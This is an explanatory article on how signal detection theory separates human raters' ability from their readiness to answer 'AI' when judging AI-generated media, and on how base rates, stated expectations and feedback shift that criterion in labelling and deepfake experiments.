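# Criterion shifts in human raters of AI-generated media, and their effect on evaluation labels

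## What raters decide, and how signal detection theory describes it

A criterion shift is a change in how much evidence a person wants before giving one of two answers, with no change in the person's ability to tell the two cases apart. The term comes from signal detection theory, a framework for decisions on imperfect evidence that took its modern form in the early 1950s through the work of statisticians and psychologists. The theory applies to doctors reading X-rays, to jurors, and to anyone judging whether AI made a photograph, a video or a page of text.

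Researchers collect large numbers of judgements about whether media is AI-generated or real. A rater, usually a person but sometimes a model used in a person's place, judges each item, and the answer, "AI" or "real", is stored with the item in a dataset as its label. If raters come to believe that fakes are everywhere and become more willing to answer "AI", the labels change even when they are judging the same kind of items as before. The labels can change a lot while the raters' accuracy on a standard test stays the same.

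Researchers use human verdicts on AI media in three ways. The first is to label items that lack provenance, a record of how the item was made. *MIRAGE* (Xia, Lin and colleagues, 2025) kept an internet image only when three annotators and the source platform's own flag all agreed on its class. The second is to select items for benchmarks. *A Sanity Check for AI-generated Image Detection* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2024) admitted an AI image to its test set only if two annotators had both taken it for real. The third is to score generators. *HYPE* (2019) rated an image generator by the share of wrong answers that people gave on 50 real and 50 fake pictures. In *The Turing Reel*, published in January 2026 by the video-generation company Runway, 1,043 people each judged ten real clips and ten clips from the company's Gen-4.5 model, and 57.1% of their answers were right.

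A rater's readiness to say "AI" distorts the results differently in each case. Where verdicts supply the labels, it affects what is recorded as the truth, and later users of the dataset have no independent record to check the labels against. Yan and colleagues took their AI images from AI-art sites, so the true class was known, but annotators readier to say "AI" would have kept fewer of those images. Where viewers' verdicts are used to score a generator, the score depends directly on their answers.

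### Evidence and a cut-off

A rater judging a photograph might notice a waxy cheek or a shop sign whose letters do not quite make a word. These observations add up to an impression of how AI-like the photograph looks. Signal detection theory treats that impression as a single number, the strength of evidence, which nobody can observe directly. AI items produce higher values on average than real ones, but values vary within both groups, so a heavily retouched real portrait can look synthetic and a good AI-generated image can look real.

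A rater's impression of the same item also varies. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces this idea to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that a sensation such as the heaviness of a weight differs from one lift to the next because of noise in the nervous system. On this view, when a rater mistakes a real photograph for AI, it is usually because the photograph looked more like AI to them at that moment than many AI images do, not because they were guessing.

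A plot of how often each strength of evidence occurs shows two overlapping bell curves, with real items on the left and AI items on the right. Because the curves overlap, no cut-off separates the two kinds completely. The rater still has to choose one, and says "AI" to every item above it. The task doesn't determine where the cut-off belongs. Wixted writes that instructions and incentives influence it, but that the rater ultimately sets it.

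A rater's answer has four possible outcomes. Calling an AI item "AI" is a hit, and calling it "real" is a miss. Calling a real item "AI" is a false alarm, and calling it "real" is a correct rejection. The hit rate H is the share of AI items that the rater calls "AI", and the false-alarm rate F is the share of real items that the rater calls "AI". The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F, so H and F determine the rates of all four outcomes.

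Lowering the cut-off raises both rates, so the rater catches more AI items but also mislabels more real ones as AI. A rater can improve on both counts only if the curves overlap less, which takes a more perceptive rater, better training or less convincing fakes.

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes how in 1949, before the theory existed, the radiologist Garland told his colleagues that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. The profession found this disturbing and mysterious until it learned that some of the disagreement came from different cut-offs. The paper also describes factory inspectors, who tend to catch fewer faulty products as a shift wears on. This is usually because they become less ready to report a fault, so remedies for failing eyesight would not help. The readiness of someone who labels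 images for eight hours may change in the same way.

### Two numbers for two things

Signal detection theory turns H and F into one measure of ability and one of readiness. Both use the function z, which converts a proportion into a distance along a bell curve. On a curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, z(p) is the point that has a share p of the curve to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1; any spreadsheet will compute it. The formulas are:

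d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The formulas for d′ and c follow from the positions of the two curves and the cut-off. Suppose the real curve peaks at 0, the AI curve peaks at d′, and the cut-off is at k, all measured in standard deviations. F is the share of the real curve above k, so z(F) = −k. H is the share of the AI curve above k, so z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives d′, the distance between the peaks. This distance measures discriminability. At 0 the rater cannot tell the two kinds apart, and larger values mean less overlap. Adding z(H) and z(F) gives d′ − 2k, so the formula for c reduces to k − d′/2, the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the peaks.

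A rater with c = 0 favours neither answer. A negative c puts the cut-off to the left of the midpoint, so the rater leans towards "AI", while a positive c means a lean towards "real". This holds only when AI items are the signal, as they are in most work on AI media, and when the formula keeps its minus sign. Stanislaw and Todorov note that some authors drop it. Textbooks call a low cut-off liberal and a high one conservative, so a rater who suspects everything of being AI counts as liberal. In misinformation research, where a hit often means recognising a true headline as true, the same distrustful rater counts as conservative. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) use both conventions in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*. They define c as above, with AI as the signal, but describe a move towards calling more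 images fake as a "conservative shift".

Runway's viewers were right on 56.1% of the generated clips and 58.0% of the real ones, so H is 0.561 and F is 0.42. That gives a d′ of 0.36, which is very poor, and a c of +0.02, which is almost neutral. The similar scores on the two kinds of clip show that the viewers as a group favored neither answer. They don't indicate "no systematic detection strategy", as the company inferred, because a group of excellent detectors with a neutral criterion would also score about equally on both kinds, but higher.

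### The cautious rater and the suspicious rater

Two hypothetical raters illustrate the difference between c and d′. The cautious rater has H = 0.6 and F = 0.2, and the suspicious rater has H = 0.8 and F = 0.4.

| | Cautious rater | Suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Discriminability d′ | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Criterion c | +0.29 | −0.29 |
| Correct answers, half the items AI | 70% | 70% |
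| Items called "AI", half the items AI | 40% | 60% |
| Correct answers, 10% of items AI | 78% | 62% |
| Items called "AI", 10% of items AI | 24% | 44% |

For the cautious rater, z(0.6) is 0.25 and z(0.2) is −0.84. The difference between these values, d′, is about 1.10, and half their sum with the sign reversed, c, is +0.29. The suspicious rater's values are 0.84 and −0.25. These give the same d′, so the two raters distinguish AI items from real ones equally well, but c is −0.29. On a scale where the real items peak at 0 and the AI items at 1.10, the cautious rater says "AI" from 0.84 upwards and the suspicious rater from 0.25 upwards.

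The cautious and suspicious raters are equally accurate on a set that is half AI and half real, because per hundred items of each kind, the suspicious rater has 20 more hits and 20 more false alarms. Suppose each rates 1,000 items, of which 100 are AI. The cautious rater labels 60 of the AI items and 180 of the 900 real ones "AI", or 240 in all. The suspicious rater labels 80 and 360, or 440 in all. Estimating the share of AI content on a platform from these labels would give 24% for one rater and 44% for the other, when the true share is 10%. If the two were the same person in January and in June, the estimate would nearly double even though the platform's content had not changed.

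The two invented raters are plausible. The 32 United States intelligence analysts in Kamali and colleagues' experiment began at about 78% correct on AI images and 67% on real ones. A single rater with those rates would have a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of about −0.17. That c falls between those of the two invented raters, nearer the suspicious one's.

### The ROC curve

The same comparison can be made for any pair of raters on a graph with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical axis, where each rater is a dot. If the two bell curves stay fixed and the cut-off slides from far right to far left, the dot moves from the bottom-left corner, where the rater calls nothing "AI", to the top-right corner, where the rater calls everything "AI". With a d′ of 1.10, it passes in order through F = 0.05 and H = 0.29, the cautious rater's position, F = 0.29 and H = 0.71 (the neutral point), the suspicious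 rater's position, and F = 0.5 and H = 0.86. This path is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. It is a straight diagonal for a rater who cannot tell the kinds apart, and it bows further towards the top-left corner as discrimination improves.

A criterion shift moves a rater along the same curve, while a change in ability moves the rater to a different one. The area under the curve measures ability independently of any cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen AI item looks more AI-like to the rater than a randomly chosen real item does, which is about 78% for both invented raters.

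Two points are not enough to show that two raters share a curve, since the bell-curve model is only one way of joining them. Some psychologists have argued that evidence is all-or-nothing, so that a person either detects something or guesses, and theories of that kind can predict straight ROC lines. When F is 0.3, a straight line through the two raters' points gives an H of 0.70 and the bell-curve model gives 0.716, a difference too small for a labelling project to notice. The gap is much larger near the ends of the curve. When F is 0.05, the line gives 0.45 and the curve gives 0.29. The choice of model therefore matters little for a modest shift around the middle, but it matters a good deal for raters who almost never, or almost always, say "AI".

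Researchers can get several points on a single rater's ROC curve by asking how confident the rater is in each judgement. A six-point scale from "definitely real" to "definitely AI" gives five points, because each boundary between neighbouring grades is a separate cut-off.

### What accuracy conceals

Experiments on AI media often use equal numbers of real and AI items, and under that condition the cautious and the suspicious rater score the same. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes a real pair of this kind. The researchers gave 19 models 198 face portraits from the pool that 1,667 adults had judged earlier. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 scored 88.6%, with real and AI images weighted equally. Adults in their twenties scored 88.5%, so accuracy alone barely distinguishes the two.

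The young adults and Claude Fable 5 differed in both discriminability (d′) and criterion (c). The young adults had a d′ of about 2.4 and a c close to 0. Claude Fable 5 had a d′ of 3.41 and a c of −0.97. It identified all 132 AI images but also called 22.7% of the real photographs "AI". If the bell-curve model holds, it would have scored about 96% with the same d′ and a neutral criterion. Across the 19 models, c ranged from −1.10 to +1.45, which is far wider than the gap between the cautious and the suspicious rater.

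Accuracy can also show a difference in ability where none exists. Wixted gives the example of two participants in a memory test. One correctly identifies 84% of the old faces and 84% of the new ones. The other correctly identifies 98% of the old faces but only 50% of the new ones, for an average of 74%. Both have a d′ of about 2, which means they can tell old faces from new ones about equally well. The second participant's accuracy is lower because they are more willing to say "old". Researchers often subtract the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, but this does not fix the problem.

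Misinformation research has already mistaken a criterion shift for better detection. Bad News is a browser game that teaches players the tricks people use to spread false stories, and more than a million people have played it. Early evaluations found that players rated fake headlines as less reliable afterwards, which looked like better detection. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) report that two of them re-analysed the available data with ROC curves and found that, in all but two cases, players had become more sceptical of true and false headlines alike and no better at telling them apart. One of the two exceptions was an Indian study that had used one set of headlines before the game and a different set after it. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 Indian participants, swapping the sets for half of them, and found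 no change in discrimination or response bias.

The intelligence analysts' results are more encouraging. After a 30-minute lesson on the flaws of AI images, their d′ rose by 0.36. Their c moved by −0.12, a shift towards answering "AI" that was too small to distinguish from chance in a group of 32. If Kamali and colleagues had reported only the share of AI images that the analysts caught, readers couldn't have known whether the analysts had become better at telling AI images from real ones or just more suspicious.

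### Perfect scores and small samples

Claude Fable 5's perfect record on AI images creates a technical problem. Its hit rate was 1, and z(1) is infinite. The same happens at the other end to a rater who never raises a false alarm. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds half an answer to each count and one item to each total:

H* = (hits + 0.5) / (number of AI items + 1)

F* = (false alarms + 0.5) / (number of real items + 1)

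Claude Fable 5 had 132 hits in 132 AI images and 15 false alarms in 66 real ones. The log-linear correction gives rates of 132.5/133 = 0.996 and 15.5/67 = 0.231, which reproduce the published d′ of 3.41 and c of −0.97. An older convention replaces only rates of 1, with 1 − 1/(2n), and rates of 0, with 1/(2n), where n is the number of items of that kind. It gives a d′ of 3.42 here. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the log-linear correction may be more satisfactory, and that its advocates apply it to every rater, whether or not a rate is extreme.

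When there are few items, the correction for extreme rates can strongly affect d′. Each adult in Kim and colleagues' comparison judged ten real and ten AI portraits. After correction, a perfect score on that many items gives a d′ of 3.38, so no adult could have matched the model's 3.41. For people in their twenties, the average of the individual values was 2.33, and pooling their answers before calculating d′ gave 2.41, which suggests that the cap explains little of the gap between them and the model. Still, Wixted advises changing the procedure when extreme rates are common, by using more items or harder ones.

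A third answer option raises a related difficulty. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), people judged their teammates to be AI or human, or answered "not sure", and the researchers left the unsure answers out of the signal detection analysis. This is defensible, but a rater with three answers has two cut-offs, so without the unsure answers H and F describe only the items outside the gap between the cut-offs. Raters who grow more suspicious may move one cut-off but not the other.

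### Where the model can fail

The formulas for d′ and c assume that both bell curves have the same spread, which is doubtful for AI media. Xia and colleagues describe the AI images in circulation as ranging from obvious fakes to forgeries that experts struggle with, and this mixture could well make the AI curve wider than the real one. Suppose it is a quarter wider, and the cautious rater, with an H of 0.6 and an F of 0.2, lowers the cut-off until F reaches 0.4. H then rises to about 0.77, instead of the 0.8 it would reach with equal spreads, and the formula gives a d′ of 0.98 instead of 1.10. An analyst would wrongly conclude that suspicion had made the rater worse at telling AI images from real ones, when only the cut-off had moved.

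Stanislaw and Todorov stress that yes-or-no answers cannot reveal this problem, so a project that stored only "AI" or "real" cannot check for it. With confidence ratings, a researcher can plot the z-values of H against those of F for each grade of confidence. The points should fall on a straight line whose slope is the spread of the real curve divided by the spread of the AI curve. A slope of 1 means equal spreads, and the example above would give 0.8. If the slope is clearly different from 1, the area under the ROC curve is a safer measure of ability than d′.

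The model also reduces everything a rater notices to one number. Kamali and colleagues collected 365 written comments from their analysts, which mentioned clues as different as odd anatomy, objects that could not work, waxy textures and impossible shadows. After the lesson, the share of comments mentioning anatomy fell from 58% to 44%, while the share mentioning implausible objects rose from 30% to 39%. Accuracy rose by nearly 40 percentage points on portraits but did not change reliably on other types of picture. Kamali and colleagues suspect that the analysts had been looking for bad hands, which a close-up of a face does not include. That explanation is shaky because the analysts initially did even worse on full-body pictures, where hands are visible.

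A rater can have one d′ and c for portraits and another pair for street scenes. A single figure for a whole batch averages over the kinds of pictures in it, so a change in the mix can look like a criterion shift. Comparisons over time need the same items, or at least the same kinds of items in the same proportions.

Finally, the calculation treats a rater's criterion as fixed throughout a batch, but there is good evidence that people's criteria drift. Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion*, simulated observers of constant ability whose criterion drifted from one decision to the next. The estimated d′ was 1.09 when the criterion was steady and lower when it drifted, although the estimate of the average criterion was still about right. The drift also made observers falsely appear to prefer repeating their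 previous answer.

Larger shifts in a rater's criterion lower the d′ estimate more. If a rater labels half a batch with the cautious rater's criterion and half with the suspicious rater's, the combined rates are H = 0.7 and F = 0.3, and d′ is 1.05, which is only a slight loss. If the criterion swings between +1 and −1, the estimate drops to about 0.68. In both cases c is exactly 0, so a rater who switched criteria halfway through looks neutral. The same arithmetic applies when answers from a crowd are pooled, so the near-zero average criterion of the adults in Kim and colleagues' data could hide trusting and suspicious people who cancel each other out.

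One way to test the model is to shift the cut-off deliberately and check whether d′ stays the same. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes such a test on language models that judged whether texts were written by AI or by people. The experimenters reversed the order of the two answer options and, in other runs, added a sentence stating that 20, 50 or 80% of the texts were AI-written. If the theory fits, both changes should alter c but not d′.

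Signal detection theory does not specify which cut-off, or criterion, a rater will adopt in a given situation, as *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* points out. Researchers have had to find this out by experiment. Vloeberghs and colleagues list feedback, expectations, instructions, money and the base rate (the true share of signals among the items) among the things that move a criterion.

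## How the expected share of fakes moves the criterion

According to signal detection theory, a rater who wants as many correct answers as possible should set the criterion based on the share of fakes they expect. If four items in five are AI-generated, an image that looks equally typical of real photographs and fakes is probably AI-generated, so "AI" is the better answer.

### The best criterion for a given belief

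Call the believed base rate p. As before, the real curve peaks at 0 and the AI curve at d′. At any strength of evidence x, the height of the AI curve divided by the height of the real curve is e^[d′(x − d′/2)]. This ratio is 1 at the midpoint between the peaks and grows to the right of it. Before looking at an item, the rater puts the odds that it is AI at p/(1 − p). Multiplying these odds by the ratio gives the odds after looking, and the rater should say "AI" whenever they are better than even. They are exactly even where

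d′(x − d′/2) = ln[(1 − p)/p]

Since x − d′/2 is the distance from the midpoint, which is what c measures, the criterion that maximises accuracy is

c* = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

With p = 0.5, the logarithm is 0, so the best criterion is neutral whatever the rater's d′. With p = 0.8, the logarithm is −1.39, and the best criterion depends heavily on d′. The table gives the rates for a rater who expects 80% of the items to be AI-generated and uses the criterion from the formula.

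| d′ | c* | H | F | Correct if 80% of items are AI | Correct if 50% are AI | Correct if 50% are AI, neutral criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.69 | 95% | 38% | 89% | 79% | 84% |
| 1 | −1.39 | 97% | 81% | 81% | 58% | 69% |
| 0.5 | −2.77 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 80% | 50% | 60% |

At a d′ of 0.5, the rater calls nearly everything "AI" because evidence that weak can hardly ever outweigh prior odds of four to one. This is sensible if the rater's belief about those odds is right, but the rater would score almost the same without looking at the items. The harder the items are to judge, the more the verdicts depend on the rater's prior belief. A mistaken belief about the base rate should therefore do more harm to the labels as generators improve and d′ falls.

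Even a moderate belief about the share of fakes can shift the criterion a lot. The viewers in Runway's test had a d′ of only 0.36. If they had expected 60% of the clips to be AI and followed the formula, they would have called about 83% of the real clips "AI". They called 42% of them "AI", so either they expected an even split or they did not act on what they expected.

The rater may also mind one kind of mistake more than the other. If a false alarm costs A and a miss costs M, the formula becomes

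c* = (ln[(1 − p)/p] + ln[A/M]) / d′

A rater who expects half the items to be AI, but considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm, should use the same criterion as one who expects 80% to be AI and considers both errors equally bad. A rater may therefore be quick to call items AI because they expect many fakes or because they are afraid of missing them, and we can't tell which from the labels alone.

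The cautious and suspicious raters from the running example need not expect very different shares of AI content. At their d′ of 1.10, the cautious rater's criterion is best for someone who expects 42% AI, and the suspicious rater's is best for someone who expects 58%. If a rater followed the formula, that change in expectation would raise the estimated share of AI content on the invented platform from 24% to 44%.

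### How far people actually move

People usually move their criterion in the direction the formula prescribes, but not as far. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, asked 319 online participants which of two squares contained more dots. On some trials, a cue indicated that one side was three times as likely to be correct. On others, a cue indicated that a correct answer on one side would earn three points instead of one. The formula gives a shift of ln(3)/d′ for both cues. When the likelihood cue came before the dots and favoured the left, the median criterion was 0.58 and the optimum was 0.76. With the equivalent reward cue, the median was 0.19 and the optimum was 0.69.

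Participants were told that the odds of the expectation cue being right were three to one, but it was right on only 66% of trials, which is about two to one. They got no feedback, and their criteria were the same in both halves of the experiment. The best criterion for the actual odds would have been about 0.46, so participants who had shifted too little for the odds they believed had still shifted too far for the actual odds.

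One explanation for the shortfall is that people mix their estimate of the base rate with an assumption that the two answers are equally likely. In *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability*, Norton, Acerbi and colleagues (2019) had people sort tilted ellipses into two categories, with feedback, while the base rate jumped without warning every 80 to 120 trials. Participants adjusted to the jumps, and the model that described them best kept a running average of recent items and pulled it towards 50:50. When people answered by pressing a key, the weights were about 0.58 on the running average and 0.42 on the even split, so someone who estimated a base rate of 80% would have answered as if it were 67%. A more complicated model, in which people reason correctly from wrong assumptions about the task, fitted about as well, so the explanation isn't settled.

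People don't seem to shift further when the items are harder, although the formula also implies that they should. In *Who Gives a Criterion Shift?*, Layher, Dixit and Miller (2020) tested 39 people on ten days, asking them to recognise faces they had studied earlier. Before each part, the researchers told participants whether 25% or 75% of the faces would be ones they had studied. Average d′ was 0.27 when participants had seen each face once and 0.85 when they had seen it five times. With those averages, the formula gives a distance between the two criteria of about 8.1 in the harder condition and 2.6 in the easier one. The actual distances were 1.20 and 1.35.

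Even so, the stated base rate had a large influence on the answers. At the average criteria in the hard condition, the false-alarm rate would be about 16% when people expected few old faces and 58% when they expected many. Whether a face really was old would change the chance of an "old" answer by only 7 to 10 percentage points. In the easier condition, the stated base rate would matter about as much, but the face itself would matter nearly three times as much as in the hard condition. So the conclusion about hard items holds in a weaker form. When the evidence is poor, beliefs account for more of the variation in answers because the evidence contributes less, not because people rely on their beliefs more.

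People varied widely around these averages, with some of Layher and colleagues' participants moving their criterion a long way in every session and others hardly moving it in any. The size of a person's shift in one session correlated strongly with its size in the next (median correlation 0.83). Personality, motivation and performance on other cognitive tasks did not explain who shifted. People who shifted little could still set very strict standards for a "high confidence" answer, so the researchers think they are unwilling to shift rather than unable. If a labelling team hears that fakes have become common, some members may change their labels a great deal and others not at all.

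Studies disagree on whether rewards shift the criterion more than expectations do. In a separate experiment, Layher and colleagues paid another 39 people five cents for a correct answer and took away ten cents for one kind of error. The formula gives the same criteria for these payoffs as for the 25% and 75% base rates, but people shifted further with the payoffs, by 2.00 on average compared with 1.27 for the base rates. Zheng and colleagues found that rewards moved people less than expectations. Layher and colleagues' participants could earn from $5 to $30 per session in the payoff experiment but received a flat $10 in the other, which may explain the larger shift with payoffs. A given penalty for missed fakes may therefore not move raters by the amount in the formula.

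### When targets become rare

In most of these experiments, the researchers told raters the base rate. Raters can also learn it from the items they see, and then the criterion may move in either direction.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the base rate of targets. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched simulated airport X-rays for guns and knives. Participants missed a considerably larger share of the weapons when the proportion of bags containing one fell from 50% to 2%, mainly because they wanted more evidence before reporting a weapon.

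The formula predicts this. A rater with a d′ of 2 who expects 2% targets, and cares only about accuracy, should miss 83% of them. This rate follows from treating all mistakes as equally bad, so it would be unacceptable at an airport, where a miss is far worse than a needless bag check. Extra rewards can reduce the effect, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that paying unequal amounts for different targets did not eliminate or reverse it.

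*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, most with targets in 2 to 5% of trials. At low prevalence, the criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher than at around 50%, a very large shift, while d′ showed no reliable change. The true effect is probably somewhat smaller, because small studies reported the biggest shifts, a common sign of publication bias. The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right.

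Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) reported the reverse in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. They showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For the first 200 dots, half came from the blue end of the range. For some participants that share then fell in steps to 6%, and they began to call dots "blue" that they had earlier called "not blue". Participants for whom the share stayed at 50% did not. The researchers used the term "prevalence-induced concept change" for this widening of a category as examples of it become rare.

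The effect persisted when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become less common, and when the drop was sudden. Asking people to be consistent did not prevent it, and offering $10 to the five most consistent participants reduced it but did not eliminate it. It also appeared when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical. Another experiment is directly relevant to settings where fakes are becoming more common. When the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, people narrowed their category of blue and rejected borderline dots that they had earlier accepted. However, the analysis of that experiment included only 22 participants, and "blue" has no correct boundary, so Levari and colleagues could not calculate d′ or c.

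### Feedback decides the direction

Lyu and colleagues, who included both Levari and Wolfe, suspected that the two effects differed because of feedback. Experiments on the low-prevalence effect had often given feedback on whether each answer was right, but Levari's had not. The new experiment used the same blue and purple dots. Each participant judged 600 dots with feedback and 600 without, and the order varied between participants. In both conditions, the share of blue dots was 50% for the first 200 trials and then dropped to 10% without announcement.

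After the drop, the 51 participants in the analysis called fewer dots "blue" when they received feedback and more when they did not. To calculate signal detection measures, the researchers split the colour range in the middle and counted everything on one side as blue. The criterion moved in opposite directions in the two conditions, and d′ hardly changed.

A second experiment, with 48 people, replaced the dots with shapes that ranged from bumpy ("Kiki") to rounded ("Bouba"). Feedback again made people stricter about the rarer shape. Without feedback, the category widened only for people who had not yet done the feedback condition. Those who had already done it kept the strict criterion they had just learned, and the drop in prevalence had no visible effect on them.

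Lyu and colleagues attribute the two directions to what people can keep track of. Suppose a rater with a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion judges 100 items, half of them targets. The rater makes about eight misses and eight false alarms and says "yes" 50 times. If only ten of the next 100 items are targets and the rater changes nothing, the rater will make about two misses and 14 false alarms and say "yes" 23 times.

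With feedback, the rater notices that nearly all their mistakes are now false alarms, and starts demanding more evidence before answering "yes". Without feedback, the rater notices only how rarely they have answered "yes". This could be because targets have become rare or because the rater has become too strict, and a rater who suspects they are too strict will start accepting weaker evidence. This explanation fits the data well, but the experiments did not measure what participants were monitoring.

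### A test on a commercial labelling app

Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, ran a much larger experiment with a task closer to data labelling than judging coloured dots. It used DiagnosUs, an app on which Centaur Labs runs image-labelling contests with cash prizes. Over six days in June 2021, 803 people made 311,842 judgements of whether a skin lesion was a melanoma, which is a cancer, or a harmless mole. Most were medical or pre-medical students, and only one described themselves as a dermatologist.

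Each contest was a block of 80 images, of which either 20% or 50% were melanomas. In some blocks the app told participants whether each answer was right, and in others it only confirmed that the answer had been recorded. Participants could do each of the four resulting kinds of block once a day, and they did not know the share of melanomas in advance. The main analysis covered 2,080 pairs of consecutive blocks, leaving out pairs with a d′ below 0.5 in either block to exclude people who were guessing.

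With feedback, people needed clearly more evidence to say "melanoma" when melanomas were rare. Without feedback, the criterion was 0.34 at 50% melanomas and 0.31 at 20%. This drop is in the direction of concept change, but it is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.47). d′ differed only slightly between the four kinds of block.

The criterion also carried over into the next block. After a block with feedback, people were less willing to say "melanoma" in the next block if the first had 20% melanomas, and more willing if it had 50%. Blocks without feedback had no reliable effect on the next one. The carried-over shifts were modest, between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations, but they were as large in the second half of the next block as in the first. They also remained when Wolfe looked only at blocks that started more than two hours apart. Wolfe compares this to education, because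 people had learned something about how to answer and didn't forget it within the hour. The paper's conclusion that the effects can last for days has weaker support, since 84% of the pairs of blocks were less than a day apart.

Participants chose which contests to enter and how many, so a few keen people supplied a disproportionate share of the blocks. Restricting the analysis to each person's first pair gave the same pattern, though some effects were no longer statistically reliable. For labelling projects, the carry-over may matter more than the low-prevalence effect itself. Training raters on items with known answers could set the criterion they use on the real batch, whatever that batch contains.

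### What experts bring with them

Experience with the material only partly protects raters against these shifts. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 25 novices and 21 professionals who review blood samples to pick out blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. The share of blast cells was 50% for 120 trials and 20% for the next 240. Both groups became stricter after the drop when they had feedback, though the professionals shifted less than the novices. Neither group shifted reliably without feedback. The number of samples a professional reviewed each year made no clear difference, but with only nine people per group, the comparison could have detected only a large one.

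While half the cells were blasts, the professionals who started without feedback had a criterion of +0.37. Novices who also started without feedback were almost exactly neutral, at +0.04. The researchers suggest that the professionals expected fewer blasts because blast cells may be rarer in their work, though the researchers did not know how common such images are in a clinic. Someone who has spent months removing fake accounts might instead expect fakes to be common in a set of photographs.

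Expectations can move the criterion without any feedback. In an earlier experiment described by Lyu and colleagues, Trueblood and others told novices and experts the share of blast cells before each block, and both groups became stricter when the share was low. Another research team gave radiologists different information about how many abnormal cases to expect in the same set of chest X-rays. The radiologists' specificity, the share of normal images they correctly called normal, fell, but the share of abnormal images they caught did not change significantly. A pure criterion shift should also have raised the share of abnormal images caught, so this result fits the theory only loosely.

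### Labelling without answers

Labelling teams seldom get feedback on the items that matter. As Lyu and colleagues noted in their work on dots and shapes, anyone who could give perfect feedback would not need people to do the task. Raters of AI media are therefore mostly in the no-feedback condition, where their criterion is influenced by what they have heard about how common fakes are and what they notice about their own answers.

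Alarm about AI content and the mix of items in a batch can move the criterion in opposite directions. Alarm makes raters expect more fakes, which lowers the criterion. But if the batch is full of convincing fakes, a rater who has said "AI" thirty times in a row may suspect that the standard is too loose and raise it. In a batch with few fakes, both influences would lower the criterion, and raters would label more real photographs "AI". If the team gave feedback on such a batch, it would tend to raise the criterion and so counteract the alarm.

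Alarm about fakes probably moves the criterion more than the mix of items does. Without feedback, the mix shifted people's criteria when they judged dots and shapes, but not reliably when they judged skin lesions or blood cells. Like photographs, lesions and cells have a true class that the rater cannot see. Stated base rates have shifted criteria in several kinds of task, but they described the specific items people were about to judge. A news report about fakes on the internet doesn't describe a particular batch, and raters may not apply it there. Experiments on deepfakes have begun to test this directly.

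A team that only counts labels cannot separate these influences. Suppose the true share of AI content on a platform rises from 10% to 30%. If the raters keep the cautious rater's criterion, the share of items they label "AI" rises from 24% to 32%. If alarm turns them into suspicious raters, that share rises to 52%. If the growing number of fakes then makes them more cautious again, the share could fall anywhere between 32% and 52%.

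## Experiments on deepfakes and AI-generated images

Experimenters know which items are real and which are AI-generated, so they can tell a change in raters' ability from a change in their criterion. Several research groups have varied either how many fakes people see or how worried people are about fakes. Most used deepfakes, which are videos, images or recordings in which AI has altered or imitated a person. Only some groups calculated c. For the other experiments, the bell-curve model gives a rough value from the published rates or ratings.

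### Fewer deepfakes, with feedback

In *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024) showed people silent 12-second clips of a single face and asked whether each was real or fake. They excluded deepfakes that had glaring faults or looked identical to the original. Each person judged 100 clips without a time limit and learned after every answer whether it was right. Half the clips were fake for one group, and 20% were fake for another.

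| | 50% deepfakes | 20% deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 73% | 55% |
| False-alarm rate F | 28% | 16% |
| Discriminability d′ | 1.29 | 1.19 |
| Criterion c | −0.01 | +0.48 |

The difference in d′ was too small to distinguish from chance, while the difference in c was very large, at 1.66 standard deviations. People who saw few deepfakes could tell them from real clips about as well as the others but wanted more evidence before answering "fake". Overall accuracy would have hidden this problem. The group that saw few deepfakes missed nearly half of them but was still about 78% accurate, compared with about 73% for the other group, because most of the clips it saw were real.

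The paper reports 180 participants per condition, but the comparison in the table probably rests on about 90 people in each group, because 913 people took part in ten groups and the degrees of freedom in the statistical tests point to the same size. The effect is so large that the discrepancy hardly matters. An earlier version of the paper, *Artifact magnification on deepfake videos increases human detection and subjective confidence* (2023), reports the large criterion effect for a different condition, in which people saw only two seconds of each clip. The published version corrects this, and its table of averages agrees with the correction.

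With 20% deepfakes and a d′ of 1.19, the formula for maximising accuracy gives a criterion of +1.16, at which people would have caught only 28% of the deepfakes. Their average criterion was +0.48, less than half as high, which is usual in other tasks too. That average includes their first answers, given before they could have learned that deepfakes were rare, so their criterion may have been stricter than +0.48 by the end of the session.

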